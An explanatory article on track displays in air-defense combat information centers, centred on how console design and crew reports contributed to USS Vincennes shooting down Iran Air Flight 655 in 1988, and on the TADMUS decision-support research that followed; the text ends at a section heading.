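# Track displays and symbols in air-defense combat information centers

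## What does an air-defense operator see?

Air-defense crews protect ships, troops and cities against aircraft and missiles that they almost never see directly. They work in a closed room. Radars and radio receivers detect an aircraft many miles away, and computers turn the detections into a symbol on a screen. Operators use the symbol and its accompanying numbers and alerts to judge whether the aircraft is an airliner, a friend or an attacker. On a warship, the room is the combat information center (CIC), where the crew displays sensor data and controls the weapons. Patriot, the U.S. Army's truck-borne missile system, has a smaller counterpart, the engagement control station.

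Air-defense crews have fired on the wrong aircraft several times. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Navy's Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner with some 290 people on board. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a course project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft in 2003, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter. It is hard to judge how much of each error came from the display, and how much from training, procedure, stress or faulty data, without knowing what the screens could show.

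### From echo to symbol

A single radar echo shows that something reflected a pulse at a certain distance and in a certain direction. When further echoes fit the same moving object, the software opens a track, a running record of the object's position, course, speed, altitude and assigned identity. According to the U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the Patriot radar searches its sector, and the software stores each detection in a data record and sets how often the radar looks at the object again. Once the track is stable, the battery reports it to its battalion.

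A track is therefore an estimate and can be wrong. The battalion's computer periodically checks whether tracks from different radars belong to the same aircraft, and an operator can order such a check on a single track. Two tracks may then merge into one, or one may split in two. When the track file is full, the computer automatically drops tracks, first those from remote units and then those of friends and low-threat hostiles beyond a set range.

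Each track gets a track number, which crews and linked ships use to refer to it. Ships, aircraft and batteries share tracks over a data link, a radio network. In 1988 the Navy used Link 11. If two ships report one aircraft under two numbers, the software has to recognize the duplicate and keep a single number. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes how Vincennes first reported the airliner as 4474, then dropped that number and took over 4131 from the frigate USS Sides. An operator who remembered the old number had to notice the change.

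Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio challenge that an aircraft's transponder answers with a coded reply. Of the several reply modes, Mode II is military, Mode III is used by both civil and military aircraft, Mode C reports the aircraft's altitude, and a valid reply in Mode 4 marks a friendly military aircraft. *Division Officer Training*, a Navy course text, lists the aircraft's type, mission and altitude among the things a reply can convey. This works best for aircraft whose codes the crew already knows. An aircraft that doesn't reply is not necessarily hostile, because its transponder may be broken or not switched on. A civil reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is civil either, since the Navy had seen Iranian military aircraft reply in Modes I, II and III.

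A person or a program then assigns the track an affiliation: friend, hostile, neutral, unknown or a finer grade such as "assumed friend". An affiliation can be based on an order as well as on observation. In 1988, American ships in the Persian Gulf had instructions to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", whatever the aircraft was doing.

The computer draws the symbol only at this point. The symbol's place on the screen shows the aircraft's position, its shape (and on some consoles its color) shows the affiliation, and a short line called a velocity leader points in the direction of flight. Much of the original information is gone by then. According to the same *Division Officer Training*, a CIC collects information from fourteen kinds of source, from sonar to weather forecasts, and discards the non-essential part before display.

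### The room on an Aegis cruiser

The CIC of Vincennes had four large-screen displays (LSDs), which were its most prominent screens. These flat panels, each 42 inches square, showed the tactical picture as a map, and the captain and his senior officers worked from them. Each panel could cover from 8 to 2,048 nautical miles, so one could show gunboats close by while its neighbor showed aircraft far off. Operators could add coastlines, range rings and air lanes, and could attach a typed tag of up to 24 characters to a track. The tag showed whatever had been typed, with no indication of how good the evidence for it was.

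The panels could not show altitude in real time. The investigators thought this important enough to explain before they began on the events.

Crew members read numerical data about tracks on their own consoles. An operator hooked a track by selecting its symbol, and its details then appeared on the character read-out (CRO), a small text display. For a hooked track, the U.S. Department of Defense lists the track number, affiliation, grid position, course, speed, altitude, IFF modes received, track quality, bearing and range. The list does not include rate of climb, so to find out whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, an operator had to read the altitude, remember it and read it again. The operator who controlled the main radar had no altitude read-out.

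The altitude on the CRO could also come from two instruments. While an aircraft was low on the horizon, the console showed the altitude its transponder reported in Mode C. Once the aircraft had climbed far enough, the console showed the altitude measured by the ship's radar.

IFF replies also appeared on a separate box called the remote control indicator. Its operator set a range gate, a band of distances from which the box would accept replies, and had to move the gate by hand because it did not follow the hooked track. If the aircraft flew on and the operator did not move the gate, the box could pick up a reply from another aircraft. The CRO showed only replies that the computer had matched to a track, so the two displays could disagree even when both were working.

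About twenty people staffed the air-defense stations on Vincennes. Six of them are most relevant to what follows, and their duties are given as they were in July 1988, after the captain had rearranged the watch for the Gulf.

| Position | Main duty in the CIC |
|---|---|
| Captain | Commands the ship and decides whether to fire |
| Tactical action officer | Runs the surface battle and the ship's movements |
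| Force anti-air warfare coordinator | Sits beside the captain, follows the air picture, advises him and reports to headquarters by radio |
| Anti-air warfare coordinator | Runs the ship's own air defense, orders radio warnings to aircraft and assigns missiles |
| Tactical information coordinator | Reports tracks over the internal voice circuits and to other ships |
| Identification supervisor | Works the IFF box and compares tracks with airline schedules |

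### The Patriot shelter

A Patriot crew works in the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a five-ton truck. It is the only part of the battery that is staffed during an air battle. According to AFCENT, the U.S. air command for the Middle East, the crew has three members: a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist. The officer and the assistant each have a display console, and the communications specialist has radios.

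In the 1987 manual, the operator at one console starts and monitors engagements, and the operator at the other makes sure that the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. Later descriptions are consistent with this. In Bertuccelli's account, the officer identifies tracks and decides on engagement, while the assistant fires and helps with track information. The U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019), an article on the enlisted specialists, also describes the officer authorizing the launch and the soldier carrying it out. This arrangement lets a second person check every launch, but both consoles depend on the same computer, so the second operator can catch a colleague's mistake more easily than an incorrect track.

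Each console's situation display is a plan view that shows the tracks, the edges of the radar's search sector, and overlays for defended sites, safe-passage corridors and zones with their own firing rules. A separate area holds tables of text, which the manual calls tabs. The console also shows alerts and the to-be-engaged queue, a list of the most threatening targets that the battery may engage. Switches surround the screen. Some set a track's affiliation, three set the firing rules for the whole area, and one, marked ENGAGE, commits a missile to the hooked track.

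An operator can call up a trace of the radar signal to classify a jamming aircraft. While the trace is on the screen, the corridors, zones and defended sites disappear from the situation display.

The information and coordination central, a similar shelter, controls up to six batteries. According to *FM 44-100-2*, another Army manual, a tactical director and an assistant operate its two consoles. The shelter has no radar and relies on reports from the batteries and neighboring units. It resolves conflicts between their identifications and sends the results to the batteries, so a battery may receive a track that already has an affiliation assigned elsewhere. If a battery narrows its search sector, the boundaries on the battalion's situation display do not move, so the director has to learn of the change from an alert or a status table.

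The manual predates the 2003 shootdowns by sixteen years, and the Army upgraded Patriot several times in between. Bertuccelli complained in 2004 that the technology kept improving while the display did not. He worked from public documents, so his remark is evidence only that the layout stayed broadly the same.

### How a captain learns an altitude

Suppose that an aircraft appears as track 2217, 40 nautical miles from an Aegis cruiser with 1988 equipment. It is flying toward the ship at 360 knots and climbing at 1,800 feet a minute. The large screen shows the captain its position, heading and affiliation, "unknown", at a glance. But the screen draws climbing and diving aircraft alike, so an airliner climbing to cruising height would look the same as a fighter descending to attack.

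The captain can hook the track himself. He moves his own hook to 2217, looks down at the CRO, finds the altitude and reads it. That takes four steps and one person, but his CRO now shows 2217 and no longer whatever he was following before. On Vincennes the captain kept his hook on the Iranian gunboats he was fighting and relied on spoken reports about the air. In that case the number travels like this:

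1. The tactical information coordinator finds 2217 on his console and hooks it.
2. He reads the altitude from the CRO: 7,000 feet.
3. He waits for a gap on the voice circuit and reports the track number and the altitude.
4. The force anti-air warfare coordinator hears him and connects the number with a symbol.
5. He tells the captain.
6. The captain connects what he hears with the symbol on the large screen.

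Reporting one altitude therefore takes six steps and three people. If the relay takes 20 seconds, the aircraft flies two miles closer and climbs another 600 feet in that time. A single altitude also doesn't show whether the aircraft is climbing. Either the whole chain runs again and the captain compares the two figures, or the man at the console compares them and reports only "climbing" or "descending". The one-word report is quicker, and a busy captain would want it, but it is someone else's conclusion, which neither he nor his adviser can check without looking at a CRO.

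Anyone looking at the display can see a track's position, heading and affiliation. To find its altitude, exact speed or IFF codes, an operator has to hook (select) the track and read the values, then usually pass them on by voice. On Vincennes, the voice circuits were also a bottleneck, because so many stations used the main one that the crew found it hard to get information across.

### What the machine does alone

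Aegis sorted tracks by rules that the crew entered beforehand. One rule on Vincennes would label an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it flew above 55,000 feet at more than 1,150 knots, higher and faster than any ordinary airliner flies. The system did not recognize types of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed in his endorsement of the investigation that the Navy had never claimed that it could, and that people had to make that judgment. People also controlled the launch that day. One operator asked for a fire-control radar, the anti-air warfare coordinator had to authorize it and select a missile, and the captain turned a firing key.

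In Patriot's automatic identification mode, the software keeps a score for every track. The U.S. Army's manual recommends this mode over identification by an operator because it is faster and more consistent. The software adds points for friendly signs, such as flying in a safe-passage corridor, and subtracts them for hostile ones, such as jamming or entering a prohibited zone. Every few seconds it assigns an affiliation based on the total. It has separate sets of point values for peacetime, heightened alert and war, so the same flight can get a different affiliation depending on which set is in use. An operator can overrule the software, but pressing the "unknown" switch clears the old affiliation and lets the software assign a new one.

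In semiautomatic engagement mode, the computer ranks the targets, and an operator must press ENGAGE for each one. In automatic mode, the computer fires on queued targets unless an operator intervenes. A track's affiliation and the firing rule in force determine whether the computer may fire on it in this mode.

| Affiliation | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind of friend | No automatic fire | No automatic fire | No automatic fire |
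| Unknown | No automatic fire | No automatic fire | Automatic fire possible |
| Hostile | Manual fire only | Automatic fire possible | Automatic fire possible |

The system defaults to "weapons tight" if nobody has selected a rule. In that state, with both automatic modes on, a track whose score falls far enough becomes a target without anyone pressing a switch, and the two people at the consoles have to notice any mistake and stop the engagement in time.

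## What did the displays on USS Vincennes show, and why was an airliner read as diving?

Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47 GMT on July 3, 1988, 27 minutes late. The Airbus climbed steadily along its assigned airway until two missiles from Vincennes hit it at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Shortly before Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key, he heard reports that the aircraft was an Iranian fighter descending toward him.

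The ship's recordings contradict the reports that the aircraft was diving. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, had the cruiser's data tapes flown to the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia. Analysts there recovered the radar track, the IFF replies, the data-link messages and the buttons that operators had pressed at most consoles. They recovered nothing from the consoles of the captain, the force anti-air warfare coordinator or the tactical action officer. The crew also reported altitudes over an internal voice circuit that does not appear on the list of circuits the ship was taping. The computer's data on the aircraft is therefore well established, but investigators had to rely on testimony for what the three senior officers had selected on their displays and what they heard.

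### The recorded flight and the remembered one

The main radar followed the aircraft up to 13,500 feet. The airliner's transponder gave 12,900 feet three seconds before the first missile hit. The altitude readings from both sources rose throughout.

Some of the crew were reading these figures correctly. Vincennes broadcast warnings to the aircraft on the military and civil distress frequencies, and recordings survive. The warnings gave its altitude as 4,000 feet at 40 miles, 7,000 at about 30 miles, then 9,000, and 10,000 at 20 miles. The ship's radio operators were therefore describing a climb until the aircraft was 20 miles away, which its recorded speed puts at about 80 seconds before the captain turned the key.

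What crew members recalled in their testimony differed from the recorded altitudes. The table compares the two, both from the U.S. Department of Defense report.

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Altitude crew members recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 4,000 | 9,800 (force anti-air warfare coordinator) |
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 (an air tracker) |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 (another console operator) |
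| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 (tactical information coordinator); 7,700 (an air controller) |
| 10 | 12,950 | 10,000 (tactical information coordinator); 7,800 (the same air tracker) |

People remembered the aircraft as higher than it really was when it was far away, and lower when it was close. Anyone who trusted both memories would recall a dive, although each altitude shown on the console was higher than the one before.

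Part of the explanation is that the crew saw a descent after the missiles hit. The radar kept tracking the wreck, and the recorded altitude fell from 10,500 feet to 8,300 in ten seconds. The air controllers' supervisor remembered 7,800 feet, and Fogarty concluded that he had seen the altitude of the falling aircraft 33 seconds after impact. He remembered a real reading but placed it less than a minute too early. The message Vincennes sent that afternoon also described a descending F-14 at 7,800 feet and 445 knots. This cannot fully explain the error, because several people also remembered hearing reports of a descent before the launch.

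### A single military reply

The crew believed they were watching a fighter before they read the aircraft as diving. At 06:50 the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14, an American-built fighter that Iran flew. His remote control indicator, a separate box that showed IFF replies, had displayed Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Flight 655 could not have sent that code, because the manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus with Mode II equipment. The only code the ship's computer ever held for the aircraft was the civil Mode III code 6760.

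Fogarty's explanation depends on the range gate, which the supervisor had to move by hand. The supervisor hooked the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, set the gate over the airfield, and left the track hooked for almost 90 seconds. In that time the hook followed the aircraft about seven miles toward the ship, but the gate stayed over the airfield. A military aircraft parked there could then answer the challenge, and the box would display its reply while the supervisor was looking at the airliner's symbol. The horizon would normally block a signal from the ground at 47 miles, but that morning a duct, a layer of air that bends radio waves along the surface, carried signals much farther.

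General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command and reviewed the investigation, called this reconstruction plausible but noted that nobody could verify the source of the signal. The reply appeared only once. The tactical information coordinator challenged the aircraft a second time after the announcement and got only a Mode III reply, but his result did not displace the first report. An operator then typed "F-14" as the track's tag on the large-screen display that served as the senior officers' map, although that identification depended on one reply.

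Other circumstances made the mistake easier to make. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas about a week earlier, and commanders had warned of an attack over the July 4 weekend. Several men believed that the ship's signals-intelligence room had already reported F-14s taking off, though the operator there denied it. The identification supervisor looked for the flight in the airline schedule, but the flight was 27 minutes late.

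The map added a smaller problem by showing the airway as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. The airliner was a little over three miles from the centerline, well inside the airway. Rogers had seen airliners keep to the centerline, so he took the offset as evidence that this aircraft was not one. Showing the airway at its full width would at least have let him see that the aircraft was inside it.

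At about 06:51, one officer saw the altitude rising slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and told Captain Rogers and the force anti-air warfare coordinator that this was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

### Reading a trend from single numbers

The CRO showed no rate of climb, so an operator could tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending only by comparing its altitude with an earlier one he remembered. He had to be sure both readings belonged to the same aircraft and, to judge how fast the altitude was changing, know roughly how long ago he had taken the first. He was doing this while following other tracks, listening to a crowded voice circuit and sometimes talking on the radio. One air controller said he was only on his fourth look at the aircraft when it was 15 miles away.

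An operator who misremembered an earlier altitude could therefore see a false trend even if he had read both altitudes correctly. The air tracker remembered 12,000 feet at 25 miles. If he had that number in mind when he next read 10,000, he would have concluded that the aircraft had lost 2,000 feet. But the recorded warning on the military frequency, where he was making challenges himself, gave 9,000 feet at about that time, so he may have formed the memory of 12,000 only afterward.

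The most important reports came from the tactical information coordinator, who, according to Crist's endorsement in the U.S. Department of Defense report, announced that the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet a mile and gaining speed. At 383 knots, or 6.4 miles a minute, that would be a descent of about 6,400 feet a minute. The tapes show the aircraft climbing from 12,370 feet at 06:54:00 to 13,500 feet 43 seconds later, or about 1,600 feet a minute. Fogarty estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of descent and the decision to fire. In 30 seconds, the aircraft would have dropped 3,200 feet at the reported rate, but it actually climbed about 800 feet.

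The coordinator recalled giving one report per mile, or about one every nine seconds. Between reports, the altitude on his CRO rose by roughly 250 feet. A busy man could miss such a small change in a five-digit number, but it does not look like a fall of 1,000 feet.

Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had mixed up range and altitude. Either he called out only the range and listeners took it for altitude, or he misread the CRO, which displayed both. The coordinator's recollections fit this suggestion well. He correctly remembered the aircraft at 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away. He remembered no change until it was 11 miles away, and then 10,000 feet at 10 miles. From 11 miles inward, the altitudes he remembered, in thousands of feet, match the range in miles. If he began reading the range at that point, he would have seen "11", which matched the last altitude he knew, and then "10"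 and "9", which would have looked like a descent of 1,000 feet per mile.

No recording can confirm this idea, and it doesn't explain the other witnesses' accounts. The operator who controlled the main radar had no altitude on his own console, but he remembered hearing that the aircraft had dropped 5,000 or 6,000 feet by the time it was 12 miles away.

### Did someone read out the wrong aircraft?

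A different account blames the track number. The data tapes support these steps:

1. At 06:48 the computer on Vincennes matched its own track of the airliner, 4474, with the one that USS Sides was reporting as 4131. It kept 4131 and told the other ships to drop 4474.
2. At 06:51 the British warship HMS Manchester joined the link and transmitted a new track under the free number 4474. This was a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, 100 to 120 miles to the southeast.
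3. At 06:52 Manchester left the link. An operator on Vincennes hooked 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Forty seconds later the computer dropped the track.

Rogers based an explanation on this in *Storm Center*, his 1992 book with Sharon Rogers. David Evans, a critic of the captain, summarized it in a 1993 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. In Rogers's account, the distant aircraft was a Navy A-6 attack jet that the destroyer USS Spruance had entered into the data system, and Manchester passed it on. The A-6 appeared on Vincennes's screens when the supposed F-14 was about 20 miles away, and Rogers said it added to his sense of an approaching threat.

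Later retellings add an exchange in which Rogers, who still thought of the airliner as 4474, asks what 4474 is doing. Somebody hooks that number, finds the Navy jet losing altitude, and answers that it is descending. Rogers thinks this describes the aircraft coming toward him. The sequence is believable, and it would mean that the display was correct and the crew had checked the wrong aircraft. But neither Fogarty's timeline nor Evans's summary of the book contains such a question from the captain.

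Fogarty wrote in one of his opinions that no Link 11 crossover occurred, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. This seems to reject the whole account, but it does not rule out that someone used the airliner's old number, 4474. Some readers could not check the sequence, because a more heavily censored copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report omits the entry on the change from 4474 to 4131.

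Evans objected that Rogers had announced that he would shoot before the aircraft reached 20 miles, so a track that appeared only at 20 miles could not have caused that decision. This is right about the first decision, but it does not apply to the final one, because Rogers let the aircraft pass 20 miles and held his fire for more than a minute.

The tapes provide a stronger objection. Even if the operator hooked 4474 in the last second of 06:52, the computer had dropped the number by about 06:53:45, so anyone who looked for it in the 20 seconds before the captain turned the key would have found nothing. The tactical information coordinator, who made the late reports of descent, also remembered the change to 4131 and correctly placed it beyond 30 miles, so he is unlikely to have confused the two numbers.

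Some evidence points the other way. The air tracker and the missile system supervisor both remembered a descent at around 20 miles, when 4474 may still have been in the system, and the tracker said he had reported it without giving a track number. The identification supervisor recalled a speed of 445 knots and the man broadcasting on the civil frequency recalled 450, both close to the Navy jet's 448. The airliner's recorded speed never exceeded 385 knots in the last two minutes. Fogarty does not mention the resemblance in his opinions, and it may be a coincidence. Nobody could recover what the captain and his adviser had hooked, so a brief mix-up at one of their consoles remains possible. Although the reuse of the number is well documented, its effect on the captain is a guess.

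### Expectation, layout and unread numbers

The tapes and testimony differed so much that Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearing had closed. Drawing on their analysis, he concluded that the tactical information coordinator had unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit a scenario he already believed, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment". Once the coordinator was sure he was tracking an F-14 that ignored warnings, he expected to see an attack profile.

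The conditions in the CIC make this credible. After a round jammed in the forward gun, the ship turned with 30 degrees of rudder at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the consoles. The lights in the large screens flickered. The coordinator thought the officer in charge of the ship's air defense was weak, and he used every gap on the voice circuit to remind the commanders of the aircraft, shouting toward the end.

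Scenario fulfillment, though, explains only why a man might accept a false descent, not where the false numbers came from. It works better combined with the range mix-up, which explains the false numbers, while expectation would explain why he didn't notice that they were wrong. The diagnosis also has little independent evidence, since the main sign of distortion was the discrepancy the doctors had come to explain. Evans complained in the U.S. Naval Institute article that Fogarty had given no opinion on whether the operators were telling the truth, and pointed out that at least four people in the CIC had testified that the airliner took off toward the northeast, when it had left toward the southwest.

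Fogarty judged that Aegis had worked as designed, and added that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computer. The coordinator's CRO showed the correct altitude, so his mistake did not come from a false reading. The display layout did more harm to everyone who depended on him, because the large screens showed no altitude. If they had, the captain and the men around him could have seen that the spoken reports were wrong.

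They could still have looked at their consoles. Crist criticized the force anti-air warfare coordinator most, who passed on the reports of descent as fact without glancing at the CRO directly in front of him. The coordinator testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them". Rogers did not normally use his own CRO because he thought his operators were better trained to read it.

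The anti-air warfare coordinator, who would normally have checked his operators' reports, might have caught the error. But Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, which left the coordinator's job to a man who had not finished qualifying for it. This officer was hardly in a position to check altitude reports in the last minute, when the tapes show him struggling to select a weapon. His console displayed "SELECT WEAPON", and five times he pressed a button that did not select one, so the message came back. Meanwhile, the missile system supervisor pressed his own button more than twenty times to request a fire-control radar, which the system would not assign until the officer had finished. The officer found the right button three seconds after the captain had turned the key.

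Crist wrote that the new arrangement had removed a double check on the information, but he did not think that Rogers could have foreseen it. He also reported an administrative censure of one crew member, whose name is redacted in the released copies. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, Admiral William Crowe recommended against the censure, and the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn.

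### Did the false altitude decide the matter?

Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the altitude report the most puzzling mistake, but thought it had probably not changed the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 identification, the track would still have been labeled an assumed enemy, and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. An attacker might send a civil IFF code or fly in an airway to deceive the ship. Even at 13,000 feet and nine miles, an aircraft was low enough to attack. In Crowe's view, better reports could not have removed the captain's real problems: he was in a surface battle, an unknown aircraft from a military airfield was heading straight for him without answering, and he had very little time.

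Crist accepted the same facts but judged them differently. He agreed that Rogers, given what he had heard, had decided correctly, but wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

The sequence of events gives some support to each. At 06:51, with the aircraft 28 miles away, the force anti-air warfare coordinator told headquarters that Vincennes intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned back. The aircraft was then climbing through about 7,000 feet, and the reports of descent that Fogarty and Crist discuss came later, so Rogers was prepared to shoot without them. But he did not shoot at 20 miles, a delay Crist attributed to the lack of any radar emissions that would confirm a fighter. Rogers fired only after the reports of descent, when the aircraft was also close to 10 miles away, the range at which he expected his missiles to become less effective. The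 record does not show how much the reports and the shrinking distance each influenced his decision.

The order of events in the last seconds is uncertain. The tactical information coordinator testified that he reported a falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. The tapes show the aircraft at 12 miles at 06:54:00, and the captain turned the key at about 06:54:05. The aircraft would have reached 11 miles at that moment or a few seconds later, so if the coordinator remembered the distances correctly, his reports came too late to influence the decision. By Fogarty's estimate of 20 to 30 seconds, however, the first report came when the aircraft was at 14 or 15 miles.

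Crowe also considered only whether Captain Rogers would have fired without the false report. A correct report might have mattered more than the absence of a false one. Fogarty wrote that altitude was one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, so a firm report that the aircraft was passing 12,000 feet and still climbing would have given Rogers a reason to doubt that it was attacking.

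Evans wrote that the investigation had concentrated on the last five minutes and ignored the earlier choices that left the crew so little time. Vincennes had been running at top speed toward the gunboats for half an hour, and the fuller copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report confirms that the ship entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. Changing the consoles would not have recovered the time lost through these choices.

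### The same aircraft seen from USS Sides

Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and shared tracks with it over Link 11. Its captain, David Carlson, also heard that 4131 was an F-14. He told Evans, in an interview for the U.S. Naval Institute article, that his console showed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet and 350 knots. He had a fire-control radar pointed at it, which normally made Iranian military aircraft turn back, but it did not react. When he looked again, it was higher. Carlson judged that it was not a threat because, as he told his tactical action officer, it was slow and climbing, it was sending out no radar signals, and no F-14 had attacked a ship before.

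This is the best evidence that a captain who saw the F-14 label could still use altitude to reach a different conclusion. The comparison is limited because Sides was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was going to pass it, not fly over it. Fogarty's 1988 findings list the reasons Carlson gave at the time: the distance at which the aircraft would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of emissions and the lack of precedent. They mention that he noted an altitude of 11,000 feet but do not include the climb among his reasons. The climb became prominent in the interview four years later, when the false report of a dive was already famous.

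Carlson did not challenge Vincennes. When he heard that Rogers intended to fire, he wondered whether he was misreading the situation, since the cruiser had Aegis and an intelligence team and might know something he did not. Two of his operators had read the IFF code as that of an airliner. They told investigators that they had reported this to the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson learned of their assessment only after the missiles had hit.

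## Which display changes did the Vincennes inquiry lead to, and did they work?

In the U.S. Department of Defense report, Fogarty and Crowe both asked the Navy, briefly and tentatively, to look again at the Aegis displays. Fogarty asked the Chief of Naval Operations to reassess the large screens so that crews could choose to show altitude on them. He also asked for a way to make the IFF range gate follow the hooked track.

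Crowe suggested a mark for "ascending" or "descending" and called for more human engineering, which means fitting equipment to the people who use it. He and the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, had watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown on an Aegis mock-up at Wallops Island. Crowe admitted they were inexperienced observers, but he thought a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest.

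| Recommendation | Made by | Problem on Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| Option to show altitude on the large screen | Fogarty | The senior officers' shared map had no altitude |
| Mark for climbing or descending tracks on the large screen | Crowe | Operators worked out the trend from remembered numbers |
| IFF gate that follows the hooked track | Fogarty | A reply from the airfield probably seemed to come from the airliner |
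| Crucial data kept apart from other data | Crowe | The important figures sat among routine ones |
| Vital data on the large screen | Crowe | Officers had to look back and forth between displays |

Fogarty's altitude figure would have let the captain reject a wrong spoken altitude report, but only Crowe's mark would have shown him at once whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The mark would not have shown how fast the altitude was changing, so a slight descent and a dive would have looked the same.

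The investigators also recommended many changes unrelated to displays. Fogarty wanted better training for IFF operators, an inquiry into the overloaded voice circuits, and missile exercises with some target drones flying like airliners. He also asked for a study of stress in modern warships, and Crist suggested using battle simulations to measure how people perform at peak load.

Carlucci approved the report on August 19, 1988. That day he said the Navy would modify the devices that display critical information on approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He gave no date or design for the changes.

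Later descriptions of the consoles suggest that little had changed by the end of the century. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (1996), Morrison, Kelly and colleagues presented an arrow that showed whether a track was climbing, and noted that officers using conventional systems still had to infer this. Crowe's mark had apparently not reached those systems eight years after he proposed it. In *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), Liebhaber and Feher still described the CRO as standard. A typical CIC had more than 20 consoles with up to eight interface formats, and crews wrote critical data by hand on a whiteboard or notepad. It is unclear whether or when the Navy made Fogarty's two changes.

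### The research program

The inquiry had a clearer effect on research. The Navy set up a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) in response to the shootdown. Liebhaber and Feher also trace the program to the May 1987 attack on USS Stark, whose crew failed to identify a threat before Iraq attacked the ship by mistake. The Navy therefore had to prevent two opposite errors. A display that makes a crew slower to fire on an airliner could also make it slower to fire on an attacker.

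The researchers began by studying how captains and tactical action officers make decisions. In an analysis of their work, 87 percent of the exchanges used to assess a situation involved feature matching, in which an officer compares events with patterns he already knows. Another 12 percent involved story generation, in which he builds an explanation for events that don't fit a familiar pattern. When choosing what to do, officers relied almost entirely (94 percent) on recognizing which tactic the rules of engagement called for.

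In simulator tests with the existing displays, experienced teams made mistakes like those on Vincennes. They confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing tracks as descending, and connected past events with the wrong track. Some teams kept their first assessment of a track whatever they learned later. Morrison and colleagues do not report how often each mistake occurred, so nobody can use the tests to estimate how likely the altitude error was in 1988. But the tests make that error easier to understand, because trained officers reversed an altitude trend in memory even outside combat.

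### The prototype, module by module

The program produced a prototype decision support system, which ran on a personal computer beside the normal displays. Its designers wanted it to show data the ship already had, in pictures wherever possible, and to leave decisions to the officers. But it automated some judgments by ranking the tracks and assessing the threat from each.

Morrison and colleagues explain the modules in terms of general limits on memory and attention. They do not match each module to an event on Vincennes, but the likely connections are fairly clear.

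The **track profile** was a side view that plotted a track's altitude against its distance from the ship. Each time an officer selected a track, the module replayed the track's history. Flight 655 would have appeared as a line rising from 900 feet at 47 miles, past 8,400 feet at 25 miles and 11,000 feet at 15 miles. Officers would not have had to remember earlier readings, and they would have found it harder to mistake range for altitude because the two were on different axes.

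The module also drew the weapon ranges of the ship and the target, which could have worked against the airliner. If the software had drawn an F-14's weapon range around the airliner, the display would have supported Crowe's argument that even a climbing aircraft was close enough to attack the ship.

The **track summary** was an improved CRO. In the version that Morrison and colleagues describe, current values appeared in cyan and older ones in gray, and an arrow showed whether the altitude was rising, steady or falling. This was close to what Crowe had asked for, but it was on the commander's own display instead of the large screen. The summary also showed IFF data from the ship's computer, so it would have shown Flight 655's civil code, but the stray military reply would still have appeared on the identification supervisor's separate box.

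**Comparison to norms** used colored squares to show how closely a track's behavior matched a template for known threats. It could have shown that a track labeled F-14 was not flying like one, but the test crews disliked the module and did not use it as intended, so the designers dropped it. It might not have helped on Vincennes, because Flight 655 was flying at about 380 knots, and the U.S. Department of Defense report gives the patrol speed of Iranian F-14s as 350 to 400 knots.

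The **basis for assessment** listed the evidence for and against the current view of a track, what was still unknown, and what an officer had to assume to accept that view. For Flight 655, the evidence for a threat would have included the departure from a military airfield, the course toward the ship and the unanswered warnings. The evidence against would have included the climb, the civil code, the position inside the airway and the lack of radar emissions. The designers wanted the list to stop officers from holding on to their first idea, a tendency Fogarty's medical advisers called scenario fulfillment.

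Below the track profile, the **response manager** showed a timeline, tied to the target's distance, of when to take each planned action. It also marked the actions the crew had already taken. A captain occupied with gunboats could have seen at a glance how much time he had left. But such a chart also shows an earlier plan as the next thing to do, and Rogers avoided firing at 20 miles only because he departed from his plan.

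A **track priority list** and an **alerts list** addressed the danger of an officer concentrating on one task, as Rogers did on the gunboats. In a revised version of the prototype, a row of buttons showed the identity, course, speed and altitude of the highest-ranked tracks, so the officer didn't have to hook them. The buttons moved when the ranking changed, to draw the officer's attention. Each button also opened a list of alerts, which showed each alert's age instead of its clock time because officers cared more about age.

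### The test with eight crews

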